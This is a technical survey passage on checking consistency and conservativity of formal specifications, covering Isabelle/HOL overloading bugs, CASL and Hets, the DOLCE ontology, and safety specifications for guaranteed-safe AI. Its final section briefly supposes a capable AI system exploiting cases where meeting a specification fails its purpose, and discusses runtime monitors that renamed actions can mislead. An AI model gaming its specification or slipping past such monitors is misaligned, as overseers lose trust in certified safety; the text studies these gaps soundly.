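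The prover Abella instead defines predicates by rules that may refer to the predicate itself. Its logic must therefore exclude definitions such as "p holds if p doesn't". *Ground Stratification for a Logic of Definitions with Induction* (2025) explains why such logics need to restrict definitions and sketches a consistency proof for one such logic. *Towards Weak Stratification for Logics of Definitions* (2026) proves the consistency of a related logic with inductive definitions, as a step towards allowing more definitions in Abella. Consistency is a weaker guarantee than conservativity, since a consistent definition can still add consequences.

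### Carving out a new type

HOL users can form a new type from the members of an old type that satisfy a predicate, such as the times at which the tank is in service. The prover adds the type and two functions, one from the new type into the old and one back. The user must first prove that some member of the old type satisfies the predicate, because HOL's rules assume that no type is empty. Without that proof, one could define the type of natural numbers below 0. The rules would guarantee that this type has a member, and the function into the old type would map that member to a natural number below 0, which does not exist.

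The nonemptiness proof isn't always enough. Kunčar and Popescu discuss a counterexample by Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's lead developer, whose only axiom is that no type has exactly three members. This is consistent with HOL's built-in types, because HOL builds its finite types from the two truth values by forming function types, so their sizes are all powers of two. But a user can then define a type with the members 0, 1 and 2, which is nonempty and contradicts the axiom.

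So type definitions are not conservative over arbitrary axioms, whereas ordinary HOL constant definitions are. Kunčar and Popescu prove that any mixture of the two is conservative over *initial HOL*, the logic before users add anything. That result doesn't cover the tank, because W′ consists of axioms, not definitions. Wenzel's axiom, however, uses a type variable to constrain every type at once, including types not yet defined. A first-order sentence can't do this, so every model of a first-order tank theory that proves "some time is in service" expands to include a sort of in-service times. Engineers who write W′ in HOL should avoid axioms about all types.

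### How Isabelle/HOL came to prove a falsehood

Isabelle/HOL supports *overloading*, which lets one constant have separate definitions at different types. The symbol +, for example, can have one definition for natural numbers and another for integers. A user can declare such a constant, use it in other definitions, and define it at a particular type later.

This made circular definitions harder to detect. In Isabelle2005 a user could declare c and define it at two types:

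c(list, item) = c(the list with the item put in front)

c(list) = ¬c(tail of the list, first item of the list)

For a list with the single item x, the second line gives c([x]) = ¬c([], x), and the first turns this into c([x]) = ¬c([x]), a contradiction. Steven Obua found the problem, and from 2007 Isabelle's kernel checked overloaded definitions for such loops. The check followed dependencies between constants, but not through types.

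In 2014 Kunčar and Popescu found a loop that passed through a type. As Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, present it, there are three steps:

1. Declare an overloaded constant c, and leave its value open.
2. Define a type τ whose members are True and c, where c is taken as a truth value.
3. Define c, as a truth value, to mean "τ has more than one member".

If c is true, then True and c are equal, so τ has one member and c is false. If c is false, τ has two members and c is true. Each definition looks acceptable alone, because τ contains True and so is nonempty, and the definition of c doesn't mention c. Isabelle accepted all three steps and then a short proof of False, from which every sentence follows.

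### The repair

Kunčar and Popescu place two requirements on a set of definitions. First, no two definitions may overlap. If one makes c False on every pair whose second member is a truth value, and another makes c True on every pair whose first member is one, they disagree about pairs of truth values. Second, no chain of dependencies may continue forever. A constant or type depends on every constant and type in its definition. In the example, c depends on τ and τ depends on c, so the chain never ends. Kunčar and Popescu prove that any set of definitions that meets both requirements is consistent.

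No program can decide in general whether every chain ends. Kunčar (2015), in *Correctness of Isabelle's Cyclicity Checker*, therefore justified a check for a restricted class of overloaded definitions. Within that class, every endless chain contains a detectable cycle, and the restriction still allows the ways Isabelle users overload constants. According to the notes to the correction patch, on the page *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, there was no observable slowdown when rebuilding Isabelle's whole distribution and its archive of users' proofs. Paulson (2025) reports in *The concept of definition* that the stricter check entered Isabelle2016 and that no user developments were lost.

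The proofs behind the repair also contained errors. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives the first machine-checked consistency proof for the logic and reports two fixable mistakes in Kunčar and Popescu's proof, both involving variable names and substitution. Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola then found a false lemma in Kunčar's argument for the checker. The lemma relied on the assumption that making a type more specific always makes it larger, but replacing α by β in the type α → β gives β → β, which has the same size. They designed a new algorithm, verified it by machine, and used it to build the first verified kernel for HOL with overloaded definitions.

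Conservativity took further work, because with overloading a new definition can make a sentence about older symbols provable. Suppose a user defines d as c before c has a definition. At that point, d is not yet provable. If the user later defines c as True, d becomes provable, although its own definition hasn't changed. A definition can therefore be conservative only for sentences whose symbols don't depend on the newly defined one. *Proof-Theoretic Conservative Extension of HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* proves this restricted conservativity for theorems, and Gengelbach and colleagues give a machine-checked proof of the version for models.

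All of this reduces trust in definitions to trust in HOL without them. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) give machine-checked consistency proofs for a core of that logic that has no type variables. If the core has no axiom of infinity, a model with one individual is enough, and plain Isabelle/HOL can carry out the proof. If the core includes infinity and a form of the axiom of choice, they also have to assume a large universe of sets. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

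### Definitions for the tank

The mediating specification for a revised tank contains W′, φ′ and a definition of each old symbol. If every definition has an accepted form, any sentence in the new vocabulary that follows from this specification already follows from W′ and φ′ alone. So if the engineers discover that temp can never fall below 25, they can look for the cause in W′ or φ′ rather than in the line that defines temp as the larger of top and bot.

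The side conditions for the definitions that the tank has needed so far are as follows:

| Old symbol | Meaning in the new vocabulary | Side condition | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| temp, after the split | The larger of top and bot | The name temp is not in use in W′ or φ′ | Yes |
| B, after the merger | A valve that never opens | The name B is not in use | Yes |
| The sort of times | Times in service | W′ proves that some time is in service | Only with that proof |
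| temp, by the minute | The highest of sixty readings | A highest reading exists and is unique | Yes |
| A, as "commanded open" | cmdA(t) | The name A is not in use | No, because W′ uses A for the measured position |

The last row is the most dangerous in practice. If the engineers write A(t) ↔ cmdA(t) anyway, they add an axiom that the valve always follows its command. They need another name for the old predicate, such as A_old.

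The axioms used in the existence proof also matter. Suppose the old specification had a function relief(t), which gives the number of a valve (1 for A, 2 for B) that is open whenever the temperature is above 100. Such a function exists if φ′ holds, but W′ alone doesn't guarantee it. An engineer who proves existence from φ′ and then adds the new axiom to W′ has in effect moved φ′ into the world model. For definitions that belong to the world model, the side conditions must follow from W′ alone.

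Where possible, the engineers should define old symbols explicitly. If they specify only that temp(t) is one of the two readings, this adds nothing to W′, since such a function exists. But when both valves are shut, with the top at 110 and the bottom at 90, φ is true if temp is 90 and false if temp is 110. No sentence about top, bot and the valves can then replace φ, so the engineers can't compare φ with φ′. An explicit definition avoids this problem because they can replace temp with its definition throughout φ.

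Even with conservative definitions, W′ and φ′ still need checking, and, as Paulson stresses, the engineers remain responsible for what their definitions mean. Defining temp as the *smaller* of top and bot meets every side condition, but a tank with a cool top and an overheated bottom then gets the temperature of its top. Paulson recommends proving basic facts about a new definition before relying on it, including facts about what it excludes. One such fact is that temp is above 100 for a tank at 90 on top and 120 at the bottom. The engineers can prove this if temp is the larger reading, but it is false if temp is the smaller.

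## How have CASL's tools checked large specifications?

A specification also contains axioms that define nothing. W and φ, for example, restrict what A and B may do without fixing when either valve is open, so neither has an approved form for definitions. An engineer can write down a model of two such axioms by hand, but needs a method for several hundred. The tools for the specification language CASL rely on the way authors build large specifications from smaller ones.

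CASL's designers wanted to unify many earlier specification languages. They produced an axiomatic language, in which users can describe a data type by its properties without giving an implementation. Mossakowski's *How to write consistent CASL design specifications* (2000) contrasts this with VDM and Z, whose users describe a system by building a model of it. The axiomatic style leaves more open at an early stage, but it does not guarantee that the axioms have a model.

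### The split tank in CASL

In CASL, the keyword *then* extends a specification with new symbols or axioms, *and* unites two specifications, and *with* renames symbols. The keyword *hide* removes symbols from the signature and their meanings from the models. A *view* is a claim that a translation between two specifications is a theory morphism.

Here is the split tank, assuming a specification NUMBERS that supplies a sort Num, the number 100, the relation > and the function max:

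```
spec OLDTANK = NUMBERS then
  sort  Time
  op    temp : Time -> Num
  preds A, B : Time
  forall t : Time
  . not (A(t) /\ B(t))
  . temp(t) > 100 => A(t) \/ B(t)
end

spec NEWTANK = NUMBERS then
  sort  Time
  ops   top, bot : Time -> Num
  preds A, B : Time
  forall t : Time
  . not (A(t) /\ B(t))
  . top(t) > 100 \/ bot(t) > 100 => A(t) \/ B(t)
then %def
  op temp(t : Time) : Num = max(top(t), bot(t))
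then %cons
  pred alarm : Time
  forall t : Time . temp(t) > 100 => alarm(t)
then %implies
  forall t : Time . bot(t) > 100 /\ not A(t) => B(t)
end

view SPLIT : OLDTANK to NEWTANK end
```

The view lists no symbols because each old name maps to the same name in NEWTANK. To rename temp to T, the engineers would add "= temp |-> T". To show that the view is correct, they must prove the two old axioms in NEWTANK.

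The three annotations describe what each extension does to the models.

- *%def* means that each model expands in exactly one way. Once top and bot are fixed, so is temp.
- *%cons* means that each model expands in at least one way. The alarm has to sound above 100 but may also sound at other times.
- *%implies* means that the extension adds no symbols and excludes no models, because its axioms already follow.

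Annotations such as %cons do not change the meaning of a specification. They let authors record an intention, which tools can turn into a proof obligation. An engineer could write %cons in front of an axiom that temp never exceeds 150, and no problem would appear until somebody tried to prove that the extension is conservative.

Such mistakes can occur without anything as conspicuous as a number. A tutorial by Kutz, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *The Distributed Ontology, Model and Specification Language (DOL)*, starts from the single axiom that penguins are birds. An extension introduces the word "animal", with the axioms that birds are animals and animals are living. Together, these axioms imply that birds are living. That statement uses only words from the original specification but didn't follow from it, so the extension isn't conservative. It would have been conservative if the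 original specification had already contained that fact.

The view SPLIT covers only "no less". Hiding makes it possible to write "no more" as a view too:

```
spec OUTSIDE = NEWTANK hide top, bot, alarm
view BACK : OUTSIDE to OLDTANK end
```

A model of OUTSIDE is a model of NEWTANK with the meanings of top, bot and alarm removed. So BACK is correct exactly when every model of OLDTANK can be extended with meanings for those three symbols that satisfy NEWTANK's axioms, which is model-theoretic conservativity. A prover can't check BACK one axiom at a time, because the axioms of NEWTANK mention symbols that OLDTANK lacks.

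### Consistency as a special case

Hutter's 1999 note for CoFI offered no uniform way for a tool to prove conservativity. In *Towards Trustworthy Specifications I*, Roggenbach and Schröder set out to prove that CASL specifications are consistent, but developed a calculus for conservativity instead.

The checks start from the models that a specification's author intends. The axioms can be wrong by admitting unwanted models or by excluding wanted ones. Proving consequences that ought to hold guards against the first error, because each proof shows that the axioms exclude certain unwanted models. But these proofs are useless if the axioms are inconsistent, so one must also prove consistency.

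CASL's tools use a model-theoretic definition of conservativity, based on the map from each model of an extended specification to its reduct. The extension is conservative if this map is surjective (it reaches every model of the original specification) and definitional if it is bijective (it reaches each one exactly once). CASL also has an empty specification, written {}, which has no symbols or axioms and only one model, which contains nothing. Every model of a specification has this empty model as its reduct, so a specification conservatively extends {} exactly when it has a model, that is, when it is consistent.

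Conservativity can be proved in steps, because a conservative extension of a conservative extension is also conservative over the original specification. One can therefore work through a long specification and check each extension, marked by the keyword *then*, separately.

### Rules that read the text

Most of the calculus consists of rules that a program can apply by inspecting the specification, without proving any theorem.

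The *Horn rule* covers axioms of the form "if P and Q and …, then R", where each part is a single statement without "not" or "or". An axiom may also have no conditions, as in an equation. An extension is conservative if all its axioms have this form and each conclusion either applies a new predicate or equates members of a new sort. This is because all the conclusions, and therefore all the axioms, are true when every new sort has a single member and every new predicate is true of everything. The alarm axiom passes, since an alarm that always sounds satisfies it. An axiom that the alarm sounds only when temp is above 50 doesn't pass, because its conclusion is about temp.

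Roggenbach and Schröder apply the rule to groups. Their specification has an associative operation with a unit e, and for every x it requires some x′ with x′ * x = e. Replacing "some x′" with a function that picks an x′ for each x turns this requirement into an equation. Every symbol is new relative to the empty specification {}, so the rule applies and the group specification is consistent. The proof takes a few lines and consists entirely of syntax checks.

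The result is also weak. The model behind it is the group with one element, and the rule would still apply if someone added the axiom that all elements are equal, which rules out every group with more than one element.

The *free type rule* is about data types whose values are built from a fixed list of constructors, each value in exactly one way. A log of events could be such a type:

```
free type Log ::= empty | add(Log; Time)
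```

The rule accepts a new free type if one can write at least one of its values without variables. Here `empty` is such a value. Without it, every log would have to be built from an earlier log, so there would be no logs, but CASL requires every sort to have at least one member.

For the same reason, the *subsort rule* requires a proof. One can introduce the sort of bytes as the natural numbers up to 255, provided the existing specification implies that such a number exists. This nonemptiness condition, which the tank's in-service times also had to meet, may be difficult for a prover to establish.

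W′ and φ′ fit none of these patterns. One is a negation, and the other has "or" in its conclusion. The calculus handles such axioms with a *weakening rule*: if an extension is conservative, so is any weaker extension that lies between it and the original. Start from a specification that has only times and the two temperatures, and define the valves outright:

A(t) ↔ top(t) > 100 ∨ bot(t) > 100

B(t) ↔ false

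Definitions are conservative, and a prover can derive both tank axioms from these two. The tank axioms are therefore a weaker extension, and the rule applies. So for any pair of temperature records, however high the temperatures, some way of operating the valves satisfies the specification. The valve V from search and replace fails this test, because no definition of V works for a record that goes above 100.

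### Sets and characters

CASL comes with a library of basic data types, which Roggenbach and Schröder used as their test case. Its specification of finite sets, for example, still needs theorem proving. Sets are built from the empty set by adding elements, but they aren't a free type, since adding 1 and then 2 gives the same set as adding 2 and then 1. The library defines membership by recursion and declares two sets equal if they have the same members. This requires a proof that adding the same element to two sets with the same members gives sets that also have the same members.

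Functions on sets raise the same issue. The size of a set is defined in two clauses:

- the size of the empty set is 0;
- the size of M with x added is the size of M if x is already a member of M, and one more than that otherwise.

If the definition left out the exception and always added one to the size, inserting the element 1 into the empty set twice would give size 2 and inserting it once would give size 1. The two sets are equal, so the specification would be inconsistent. A recursive definition on sets therefore needs a proof that its result doesn't depend on how the set was built.

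The specification of characters is much longer, at about 1,000 lines and 800 axioms, but nearly all the axioms are definitions, such as the names of the 256 characters and the predicate "is a digit". The rules remove these without theorem proving, leaving the natural numbers, the sort of bytes, and a free type that wraps each byte as a character. Only one step needs a prover, to show that some natural number is at most 255. Roggenbach and Schröder think that a prover given all 800 axioms at once would almost certainly have failed.

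They checked five parts of the library, with more than 80 specifications and roughly 2,500 lines. The characters and the sets depend on the natural numbers, whose consistency these proofs assume. The calculus can't be complete, because no program can recognise every conservative extension. It also had no rule for one of CASL's constructs. Data types are probably easier to check than a world model, since their specifications consist mostly of definitions and equations, while a world model may contain many more axioms like W.

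### When two conservative parts do not combine

The calculus also has a rule for adding a conservative component, such as the alarm, to a larger specification. The result is again conservative if models always *amalgamate*, meaning that any two models that agree on their shared symbols have exactly one common extension to the combined signature.

Taking the union of two signatures causes no trouble in ordinary first-order logic with sorts, but it does in CASL because CASL treats a subsort as a separate sort with a function that embeds it in the larger one. Roggenbach and Schröder's example, which has two sorts and two functions, carries over to the tank as follows.

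1. The shared specification has a sort of times, a separate sort of in-service times, and a function f from in-service times to times that never takes the same value twice.
2. A component declares in-service times to be a subsort of times and requires f to be the embedding, so that f sends each in-service time to itself. This is conservative, since nothing has yet settled how the two sorts are related, and any such f can serve as the embedding.
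3. The tank specification has also declared the subsort, with a function g as the embedding. It leaves f open, so f(t) could be the moment one hour after t.
4. Someone plugs the component into the tank specification. There is only one embedding, so f and g must now be equal, and f(t) can no longer be an hour later.

The combination has added a consequence about f, although the component passed its check. This happened because both sides introduced the embedding separately and the shared specification didn't include it. Whether amalgamation holds is undecidable in general for CASL, but a fast algorithm covers the cases that come up in practice.

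### From the CASL Consistency Checker to Hets

Lüth, Roggenbach and Schröder (2004), in *CCC*, turned the calculus into a program, the CASL Consistency Checker. Its small core contains the rules, and tactics combine them into longer steps. The implementation's type system protects the core, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof but shouldn't be able to produce an invalid one. Separate checkers handle the syntactic conditions, and the program passes the remaining obligations to a theorem prover for CASL. That prover tied the program to one release of Isabelle, and the University of Bremen warns users that they need Isabelle99-2, not the newer Isabelle2002.

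Work on checking CASL specifications continued in the Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets), the program that carried the state-machine proof from a modal logic into CASL. Hets displays a library as a *development graph*, in which nodes are specifications and arrows show how they depend on one another. A view such as SPLIT becomes an arrow with a proof obligation attached. *HETS User Guide* (Mossakowski, 2004) describes a version that shows open obligations in red and proved ones in green, though its proof engine was still unfinished.

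*Specification refinements* (Codescu, Mossakowski and colleagues, 2017) reports that Hets supported about 25 logics and could call on a range of provers and model finders. Hets also had a conservativity checker for first-order CASL specifications. The checker's calculus is sound but necessarily incomplete, so engineers can rely on a "yes", but an extension that doesn't get one may still be conservative.

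Hets also reads DOL, an Object Management Group standard language for relating specifications in different logics. In DOL, users can state that one theory is a conservative extension of another, or that a view holds between theories in different logics.

Hets is still available as free software, with a web interface, a Docker container and packages for Ubuntu 22.04. It supports several provers, including SPASS, Vampire and Isabelle. Some of the build instructions list old libraries, such as GTK 2, so a team starting now would do better to use the container.

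### Specifying how to build a model

The keyword *then* describes how the text of a specification fits together. A program or a model may need to be assembled differently, so CASL also has *architectural specifications*. An architectural specification lists *units*, each with its own specification, and states how to combine them. A unit can be a single model, or it can be *generic*, which means it is a function that extends any model of one specification to a model of another, leaving the original part unchanged.

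For the tank, one unit could be a temperature record and another a generic unit that adds valves to any record. The second unit's builder may rely only on the specification of temperature records, not on the particular record the first team chose. If the specification allows a record to reach 150, the generic unit must be able to add valves to a record that does. So a suitable generic unit exists exactly when the specification with valves is conservative over the one without them.

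*Refinement trees* (Codescu and Mossakowski, 2011) uses a standard benchmark, a program that controls the water level in a steam boiler. The design has four generic units in a chain. The first adds the messages that the system sends and receives, the second adds its states, the third adds message analysis and failure detection, and the fourth adds the control system itself. Some units split further. Failure detection, for example, becomes a component with its own architecture. In the resulting *refinement tree*, branches divide a task into components, and other links replace a specification with a more detailed one. When Codescu and Mossakowski checked an earlier published version of the design with Hets, they found some minor mistakes.

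A user of Hets can select a node in the tree and choose "Check consistency". At a branching point, Hets goes through all the components. It generates an obligation to prove consistency for each unit that is a single model, and an obligation to prove conservativity for each generic unit. If every component passes, the whole design has a model. This check is worth running early because correct refinement cannot turn an inconsistent specification into a working program.

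### DOLCE and the model finders

The hardest published test of this approach is probably the consistency proof for DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering. The Laboratory for Applied Ontology in Trento developed DOLCE as a *foundational* ontology. Its several hundred first-order axioms cover very general notions, such as part, quality and dependence, which people can specialise for a particular field. It divides most of the world into *endurants* (roughly, objects) and *perdurants* (roughly, processes).

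If an ontology like this is inconsistent, an automatic prover has a fair chance of finding the contradiction. Provers had already found several contradictions in SUMO, an ontology with several thousand axioms, and its maintainers corrected them. Showing that no contradiction exists is much harder. The obvious tool for this is a *model finder*, a program that searches for a finite model.

Kutz, Lücke and Mossakowski, in *Modular Construction of Models*, tried several model finders on two small parts of DOLCE, one of which is about parthood. In its finite models, the objects are the nonempty subsets of a finite set, and "part of" means "subset of". The *atoms*, objects with no smaller parts, are the subsets with one member, so a model with four atoms has 15 objects. Two of the programs, Darwin and Paradox, found the model with one atom, but when searching for one with four, they ran for two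 days and stopped with error messages. A third program found a four-atom model in five to ten minutes, after some adjustment of its settings.

The other part is about constitution, the relation between, say, a statue and its clay. The third program used 14.8 gigabytes of memory just to prepare its input for this part, and a fourth ran for several days without finding a model with four atoms. Several weeks of computation on DOLCE as a whole produced no result.

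### Proofs that come too cheaply

The alternative is a relative consistency proof, like the one that interpreted the renamed tank in real arithmetic. Kutz and Mossakowski organise such proofs in *conservativity triangles*. To show that a large theory is conservative over a small one, they extend the small theory by definitions and interpret the large theory in the extended theory. The proof that the tank is conservative over its temperature records followed the same pattern, using definitions of A and B.

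They see two problems with doing this for all of DOLCE at once. If the large theory has more than about ten nontrivial axioms that the small one lacks, the proof may become unmanageable. And if the proof does succeed, it often does so only by leaving most of DOLCE's categories empty. An axiom such as "every mental object depends on some agent" is then true because there are no mental objects. DOLCE's designers don't regard models with empty categories as proper models, and users have no reason to care about them, since they want to know whether they can fill the categories with objects from their own field.

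The tank that never overheats is a model of the same kind, and so is the one-element group. In each case the proof of consistency is correct, but it shows almost nothing about hot tanks, mental objects or nontrivial groups. Requiring one hot moment was enough to fix this for the tank, but DOLCE needs a model in which every category has members, and building one was the difficult part.

### A decomposition that failed and one that worked

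Kutz and Mossakowski therefore wrote an architectural specification to build a large model of DOLCE from smaller ones. Each step had to be small enough for a person or prover to handle, but it also had to contain all the important axioms about any symbol it introduced, because a later step can't change what an earlier one has fixed. The resulting models also had to fit together.

They first tried following the structure of the DOLCE ontology, which introduces notions such as parthood for broad categories and passes them down to narrower ones. They built models for the broad categories first and planned to add the detailed taxonomy near the end. This approach covered most of the subtheories and then, in their words, "badly failed". The axioms about dependence connect categories in different parts of the taxonomy. For example, a mental object can be present only when some particular physical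 agent is present. By the time they reached these axioms, they had already fixed when each object is present.

For the second attempt, Kutz and Mossakowski started with eight of the narrowest categories of endurants, including societies, physical agents, mental objects and amounts of matter, and combined them into broader ones. They also switched from single-sorted logic to CASL's logic with subsorts, so that each step could add a category without rebuilding the whole domain.

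This created a problem with sums. DOLCE requires any two endurants to have a sum, an object made up of both. It also requires most of the broader categories to contain exactly the members of their subcategories. The sum of a physical agent and a lump of matter belongs to neither object's subcategory, so the broader category can't contain it. Kutz and Mossakowski dropped the requirement of sums for the intermediate categories and restored it at the top, where DOLCE has a category called "arbitrary sum". If the sum of two objects already existed within the physical or the non-physical endurants, they kept it. Otherwise, they added a new object to "arbitrary sum". Every sum of a physical and a non-physical endurant went there.

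Dependence was still difficult because of the barrier between units. The builder of the mental objects has to find a physical agent for each of them to depend on, but may use only what the specification of agents guarantees, and it doesn't guarantee that any agent is present at the right times. Kutz and Mossakowski solved this by strengthening that specification to require one eternal agent, present at every time, so that mental objects can depend on it whenever they are present. They used ten such eternal objects in all.

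Adding requirements can make a consistency proof easier, just as a stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction because each step may assume more. Whoever builds the agents has to do slightly more work, but everyone who builds on them can assume more. Kutz and Mossakowski prove that if the strengthened design is consistent, so is the original.

### Thirty-eight units

The finished architecture has 38 units. Only the first is a single model, of a theory of time intervals and their parts, and a model finder produced it directly. The other 37 are generic, so each required a proof that one theory is conservative over another. The design combines models at 18 points, and Hets checked automatically that these models amalgamate. The subsorts made this check nontrivial.

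The conservativity proofs were partly automatic, but someone had to supply the definitions for each triangle. The mental objects, for instance, can be any small finite collection whose members are always present. With the right definitions, a prover such as SPASS could easily verify the rest. Hets also discharged some proof obligations by itself where the same theory recurred for different categories. The architecture was the least automatic part, as Kutz and Mossakowski designed it by hand and rearranged it several times.

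The resulting models are rather artificial, with mental objects that last forever, but their categories have members. The units are also independent, so someone who wants more realistic mental objects can replace the unit for them and prove one conservativity statement again, without repeating the other 36 proofs. A single large model found by search would not have allowed this.

The construction also revealed a possible flaw in DOLCE, although DOLCE is consistent. DOLCE requires any two perdurants to have a sum, and every perdurant to be either an event or a *stative*, such as a state or an ongoing process. Unlike endurants, perdurants have no category for arbitrary sums. The sum of an event and a stative must therefore be one or the other, and Kutz and Mossakowski had to choose arbitrarily. An ontologist might reasonably want it to be neither. Kutz and Mossakowski suggest that a search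 for a single model would probably have missed this problem, because an arbitrary choice is enough to satisfy the axioms.

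## What can these checks establish about an AI system's safety specification?

Researchers working on *guaranteed-safe AI* aim to prove properties of AI systems, as the tank's engineers do for a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues state the general scheme mathematically, starting from fixed sets of world states, actions and observations.

- A *policy* describes the AI system. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns probabilities for the next action.
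- A *world model* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the designers may not know the exact probabilities.
- A *safety specification* gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that φ holds throughout a run.
- A *verifier* computes or estimates that number.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range, for example at or above 0.999.

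Splitting temp into top and bot changes the set of states, so the old specification assigns no number to the new world model. The definition has no rule for writing a replacement specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a formal specification to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. A system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, which rules out goals such as "as little harm as possible, without limit". The specification may also need to be highly accurate because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that plans well will find the cases where meeting the specification does not serve its purpose. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur.

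### How a certificate survives a change of vocabulary

In the simplest case, the verifier's certificate is a proof of φ from W and C, where C describes the tank's controller, for example "A is open whenever temp is above 95".

If σ is a theory morphism from W to W′, the engineers can translate the proof line by line into a proof of σ(φ) from W′ and σ(C). They still have to check that the real controller satisfies σ(C), which is "A is open whenever the larger reading is above 95". A controller that reads only the top thermometer doesn't satisfy it. They also have to check that the new requirement φ′ follows from σ(φ) and W′, which is the "no more" half of the two-way test.

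The "no less" half of that test and the conservativity of W′ over W guard against making certification easier by weakening φ′ or adding assumptions to W′. Neither is needed to transfer the certificate.

### Does anyone check rewritten safety specifications this way?

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use theory morphisms or conservativity to check a rewritten safety specification for an AI system, though several projects come close.

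In its 2024 call for theory proposals for the *Safeguarded AI* programme, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asked for a language that could state and verify three relations between world models: exact simulation, sound abstraction, and approximation within a bounded distance.

A coarse world model is a *sound abstraction* of a detailed one if it allows everything the detailed one allows. Suppose the split tank's top can warm from 90 to 104 in one step while the bottom stays at 80. In the old vocabulary, temp goes from 90 to 104, so a sound abstraction must allow that step. Sound abstraction is close to a theory morphism between world models. If W′ proves σ(W), then every run that W′ allows becomes a run that W allows when the engineers translate it back using the definition of temp.

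ARIA also wanted version control, so that a small change to one component would require only small changes to the proof certificates. It did not ask for a way to compare a rewritten specification with the original. The 22 theory projects in its *Safeguarded AI* programme include one called "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A theory of specification languages" and another on double categorical systems theory. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) presents related mathematics about maps between systems and when those maps combine along the same connections as the systems themselves. Such a theory could support the checks for systems built from many parts, but it does not itself check a specification.

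*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) sets out the programme's current aims. Because AI had advanced faster than expected, ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools, and it chose cybersecurity as the first application. The planned tools include a database in which many AI agents can edit world models, specifications and proofs at once. When two edits conflict, the database should identify the constraint they violate. This would expose contradictions, but not the problem with the search-and-replace merger of A and B, which is consistent but still implies that the tank never gets hotter than 100. The plan does not include checks based on theory morphisms or conservativity.

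The closest match to the tank's changes comes from runtime verification, which checks a system's log of actions while the system runs. Bernabei and Pugliese (2026), in *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets*, ask what to do when an update renames, splits or merges the actions in the log. In their example, a monitor checks that a system sends only encrypted messages, and it recognises encryption by an action called Encryptor. An update replaces the encryption component, and the log now contains CryptoEngine instead of Encryptor.

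Their method looks at the actions immediately before and after each occurrence. It treats each unbroken run of unfamiliar actions as a single unit and compares the old and new logs with those units masked. If the surroundings match, CryptoEngine is a candidate replacement for Encryptor. The monitor's formula then changes by a rule that depends on the kind of update:

- After a renaming, the new name replaces the old one.
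- If several alternative actions replace one, "a" becomes "u₁ or u₂".
- If a sequence replaces one action, "a" becomes "u₁, and then u₂".
- If one action replaces several, the new formula uses the neighbouring actions to tell which old action each occurrence stands for.

The last rule would avoid the worst effect of merging valves A and B, provided the two valves previously opened in different circumstances. Bernabei and Pugliese present the rules as heuristics and warn that those for sequences and mergers are not sound for arbitrary formulas. They also show that systems with matching neighbours can still differ. A system with the runs *axyb* and *cxyd* has the same neighbours as one with *axyd* and *cxyb*, but only the first guarantees that every run starting with *a* ends with *b*.

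A replacement component that passed messages on unencrypted would occupy the same place in the log as Encryptor, so the method would propose it too. The original formula is also flawed, because it requires, at every step, that no message be sent until Encryptor occurs. With one action per step, this forbids sending altogether, since Encryptor can't occur at the step when a message is sent. Renaming the action doesn't fix this error.

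It would make sense to combine the two approaches, using heuristics to propose a translation and proof obligations to test it. In *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) propose a similar approach, in which maps between institutions would carry AI-generated specifications from one formal language to another, but this part of their work is a research vision and not a working check. Such a check would be useful because, as they note, small differences in the wording of a prompt can lead a language model to write materially different specifications for the same requirement.

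Other work uses the same mathematics for different purposes or leaves the problem for later. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses institutions to apply theorems from elsewhere to models of AI agents. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines morphisms between models of what people believe, and translations from one list of numerical features to another, but it doesn't translate formal specifications. *Semantic Fusion* (2026), on coordinating many agents, assumes a fixed vocabulary. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026) leaves tests with a changing vocabulary to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "living assurance specification" that teams would share throughout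 a system's life. It would be validated by consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review.

### The mean passes every check

Even a team that ran every check could adopt a dangerous translation. Suppose the engineers define temp as the mean of top and bot instead of the larger of the two, and write φ′ to match:

∀t ((top(t) + bot(t))/2 > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t))

This φ′ is σ(φ), so every proof obligation holds and the two-way test succeeds. The mean is explicitly defined, so it adds nothing to the new theory. The retraction that sent both top and bot back to temp still works, because the mean of temp and temp is temp. The specification also has a model in which the tank overheats, with both ends at 110 and A open.

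If the top reaches 150 while the bottom is at 40, the mean is 95, so both valves may stay shut. Under the original definition, temp is 150, so a valve has to be open.

The same retraction works for any formula f(top, bot) that gives x when both readings are x, however strange it is. Here are four such formulas, with W′ containing only the rule that the valves are never both open:

| temp means | Top 150, bottom 40 | Top 90, bottom 120 | Top 110, bottom 130 |
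|---|---|---|---|
| The larger reading | 150: valve needed | 120: valve needed | 130: valve needed |
| The mean | 95: no valve needed | 105: valve needed | 120: valve needed |
| The top reading | 150: valve needed | 90: no valve needed | 110: valve needed |
| Twice the top minus the bottom | 260: valve needed | 60: no valve needed | 90: no valve needed |

The last formula allows both valves to stay shut when the whole tank is above 100, and none of the checks detects this. The old theory has one temperature at each time and no axiom relating it to a second thermometer's reading.

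The choice between the larger reading and the mean depends on why somebody wanted φ, and the axioms don't include the reason. The larger reading is the natural choice if the valves exist to stop the liquid boiling anywhere, but the mean may be better if they exist to limit the total heat in the tank.

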